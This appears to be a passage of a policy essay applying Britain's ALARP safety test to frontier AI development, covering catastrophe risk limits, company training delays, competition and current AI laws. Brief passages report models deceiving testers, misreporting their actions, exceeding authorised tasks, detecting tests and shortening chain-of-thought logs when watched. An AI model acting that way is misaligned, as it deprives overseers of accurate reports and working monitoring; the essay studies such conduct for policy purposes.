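The test's result changes when the chance of a catastrophe per release is about 1 in 60 million. The resin company faced a similar difficulty with its program's failure rate, but it could narrow the range with a few thousand simulated runaways. By the same formula, a developer would need about 276 million releases without a catastrophe to be 99% confident that the chance per release was below 1 in 60 million. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, where it would also affect the test's result most.

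For a smaller catastrophe, such as a model helping someone kill 10,000 people, the loss is about £22.6 billion, and the £3 billion precaution is compulsory if it cuts the risk by at least 1.3 percentage points. Experts could at least argue about a probability of that size. But an annual risk of 1.3% would be more than 60 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 or more people. At a factory, the company would have to stop the work, and the question of gross disproportion would not arise.

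### Someone has to set the limit first

In the British framework, a company may use gross disproportion as a reason to stop reducing a risk only if the risk is already below the limit of tolerability. Applying ALARP to a model that might cause a global catastrophe therefore requires a limit for that kind of risk, and the British figures don't include one.

One approach is to start from the limit for a member of the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. A model with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing everyone would just meet this limit for each person, although the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. Another is to start from the limit for disasters, which is 1 in 5,000 a year for fifty deaths, and lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for 8 billion deaths would then be 1 in 800 billion a year. The two answers differ by a factor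 of 80 million. HSE designed neither starting figure for this purpose, and cost-benefit analysis cannot determine which one to use.

The companies and their critics mostly avoid numbers. Amodei writes that people can never reduce AI's risks to zero but can make them "very small" with the right choices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk "very small" would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The two may disagree about the facts, about what "very small" means, or both, and readers could tell which if each published a figure.

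Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports this power but expects unavoidable disputes about how to use it, given the state of risk assessment. A published limit would prevent an official or a company from choosing the limit after seeing which model it would stop, but people would still disagree about whether a given model exceeded it.

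### Delay as a precaution

A chemical company that finds a faulty valve can postpone opening the plant until engineers replace the valve. A postponement reduces risk only if somebody uses the time to improve the system or prepare for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point in Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns by AI companies, and asked for "serious preventative controls" that he thought were still missing.

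In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that no incident prompted the decision. The company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before starting.

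Lifland reports that the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities in the AI Futures Project's model is 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so most progress toward those capabilities does too. If the purpose were to give the world more time, the company would give up 42 days of pretraining to gain 2 or 3 days.

Anthropic's stated purpose was different, so most of the benefit should come from what its staff do during the delay. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. An ALARP assessment would need an estimate of how much these changes reduce the chance of a theft or a misaligned model. The number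 of fixes doesn't measure that reduction, for the same reason that a count of software defects is a poor guide to failures. Some of the work would have happened without the delay, so the assessment should count only the rest as a benefit of the delay.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Lifland expects that if such a wait continued while AI took over its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland's estimates are all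 medians of very wide ranges.

Under HSE's rule for choosing between options, Anthropic would have to explain why it waits 14 days when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends at least 60. Competition is the likely reason, since Amodei wants the longer wait to bind every frontier developer.

The burden of proof would cause Anthropic another problem. A mine owner relying on Edwards would have to produce the actual assessment, including the alternatives it had considered. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can verify when pretraining starts. It accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

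OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, was closer to applying a pass mark than to weighing costs. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off" and that the model had not quite met the bar.

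Withholding a model does more to protect users than to protect anyone from what happens inside the company, and Jain said the bar was particularly high for models released to users. Mowshowitz records in *AI #195* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the company may have given up only about a month of sales. To make an ALARP case, OpenAI would have to show that it could not have improved the later version further at a reasonable cost, and passing a fixed bar doesn't show that.

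OpenAI treated an earlier Astra model differently. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. About half the time, the model recognised that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under the British test, such a finding would count against the company, because the duty holder has to show that it has done enough to reduce the risk.

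### Competition on both sides of the scale

Competition makes a delay more expensive. When a delay only postpones sales, as when oil stays in the ground during repairs, HSE lets a company count little more than the interest on those sales as a cost. Suppose a model would earn £100 million a week for a year. If a six-week delay moves all of those sales back by six weeks, the company loses £30 million in interest at 5% a year. If rivals will make the model obsolete on the same date whether or not it is delayed, the company loses six weeks of sales, or £600 million. Frontier models are usually closer to the second case.

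The cost of a delay is hard to observe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that a training pause in September had a real competitive cost. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced his delay. But Tech Trenches notes that funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock was joining a set of global indexes, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing.

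HSE ignores a duty holder's finances, so a company could not skip a precaution just because the cost would ruin it. A developer that would go bankrupt if it waited six weeks would have to take the same precautions as a richer rival. It could probably count the sales it lost to that rival as part of the sacrifice, but not the fact that losing them would bankrupt it.

This is harsh on a company whose rivals don't owe the same duty. HSE can hold competitors to the same standard because it enforces the law against every chemical plant in Britain. AI developers compete across borders, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The British test has no exemption for companies whose rivals have weaker requirements, but 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system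 without comparable ones.

A developer might make a better argument by questioning the benefit of the safety work. Suppose six weeks of work would lower the chance that its model causes a catastrophe by 4 in a million, but the delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, raising the chance of a catastrophe by 3 in a million. The net reduction would be only 1 in a million. If the rival added 5 in a million instead, the delay would increase the overall risk.

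When a precaution moves risk from the same hazard onto other people, HSE's rule is that the company subtracts that risk from the precaution's benefit. HSE's example is a ventilation system that protects workers by blowing fumes out over the neighbours. But the company in that example releases the fumes itself, whereas a rival AI developer makes its own decisions and would owe its own duty. Similarly, a mine owner could hardly justify leaving a roof unsupported by arguing that the miners would otherwise work in a worse mine.

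If every developer could use the argument, all of them might refuse a delay that would be worthwhile if they made it together. Suppose two identical developers each face the choice above. A delay costs each of them £200 million, and society values a 1 in a million reduction in risk at £10 million. A developer that delayed alone would spend 20 times the benefit, so at a factor of 10 it may refuse. If both delay, neither overtakes the other, and together they reduce the risk by 8 in a million. That reduction is worth £80 million and costs £400 million, or 5 times the benefit, so the delay becomes compulsory. The cost would probably fall as well, because neither would lose customers to the other.

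The four resin vessels had the same problem with a shared software tool, but one company owned all four, whereas no single body is responsible for all frontier developers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 of their employees, asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together, because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An ALARP duty on individual companies would stop a company from using its rivals' behaviour as a complete excuse, but it would not replace that international effort.

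### Good practice that changes within months

A chemical company can skip most of these calculations by following relevant good practice. Frontier AI has common practices, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing a safety framework, but these may not count as good practice, especially when the technology changes so quickly. Developers check a model partly by reading its chain of thought, a written log of its reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours, the earlier Astra model wrote a much shorter log when testers told it that someone was reading it. A method that worked well on one generation of models may therefore reveal little about the next.

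In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that developing mature practices through research alone could take decades, and that companies should instead adopt rough versions early and revise them as they learn. He expected them to be "under-explained and under-justified", and suggested that critics pay more attention to how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

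This is a sensible way to develop good practice, but an early version can't yet serve as good practice under ALARP. If nobody has explained why a test is sufficient, a company that runs it hasn't shown that a stricter test would be disproportionate. A regulator could still recognise some practices that change more slowly than the tests, such as giving outside evaluators full access, checking whether a model can detect that it is being tested, and reporting incidents. Feakins and colleagues likewise want standards for particular AI hazards, because engineers in other industries derive detailed safety requirements from such standards.

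### What current laws and bills ask for

ALARP combines a limit with a duty to keep improving below it. Most AI laws have at most one of these.

The EU AI Act comes closest to the ALARP test in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, and to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The design requirement appears stricter than ALARP. In Edwards, Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", because it allows for cost. However, Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate, and the word "reasonably" may allow providers to consider cost.

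A different part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how far they must reduce those risks. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, uses acceptable risk as the standard. A developer that signs the code sets criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them, and proceeds only if the model meets them.

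California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but sets no maximum probability. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that modelled it on California's law.

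The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would apply the same approach nationally. According to Mowshowitz's early reading in *AI #179 Part 2*, it does not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level. Its sponsor has since revised it, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version still sets no binding federal safety standards. The proposed MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act would also let the government block dangerous models. None of the three bills was law in early December.

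| Law or proposal | Required state of the risk | Who sets the level first |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 1974 Act | As low as is reasonably practicable | The duty holder, subject to HSE and the courts |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Acceptable, and reduced as far as technically feasible | The provider, subject to regulators |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Mitigated, to no stated level | Not stated |
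| EU code of practice | Acceptable | The developer, which must justify its criteria |
| California's SB 53 | No stated level | The developer, in its framework |
| New York's bill as first passed | Not unreasonable | The developer, subject to the courts |
| FRONTIER Act | No stated level | The developer |

Suppose a model already meets its developer's own criteria, and a further precaution would cost £20 million and remove £5 million worth of risk. Under the European code, the developer could stop, because the risk is already acceptable. Under California's law, it would have to act only if it had committed to do so in its framework. A court applying New York's original wording might well have excused the developer, since the cost exceeds the benefit. Under ALARP with a factor of 10, the developer would have to take the precaution, provided that someone could justify the £5 million estimate.
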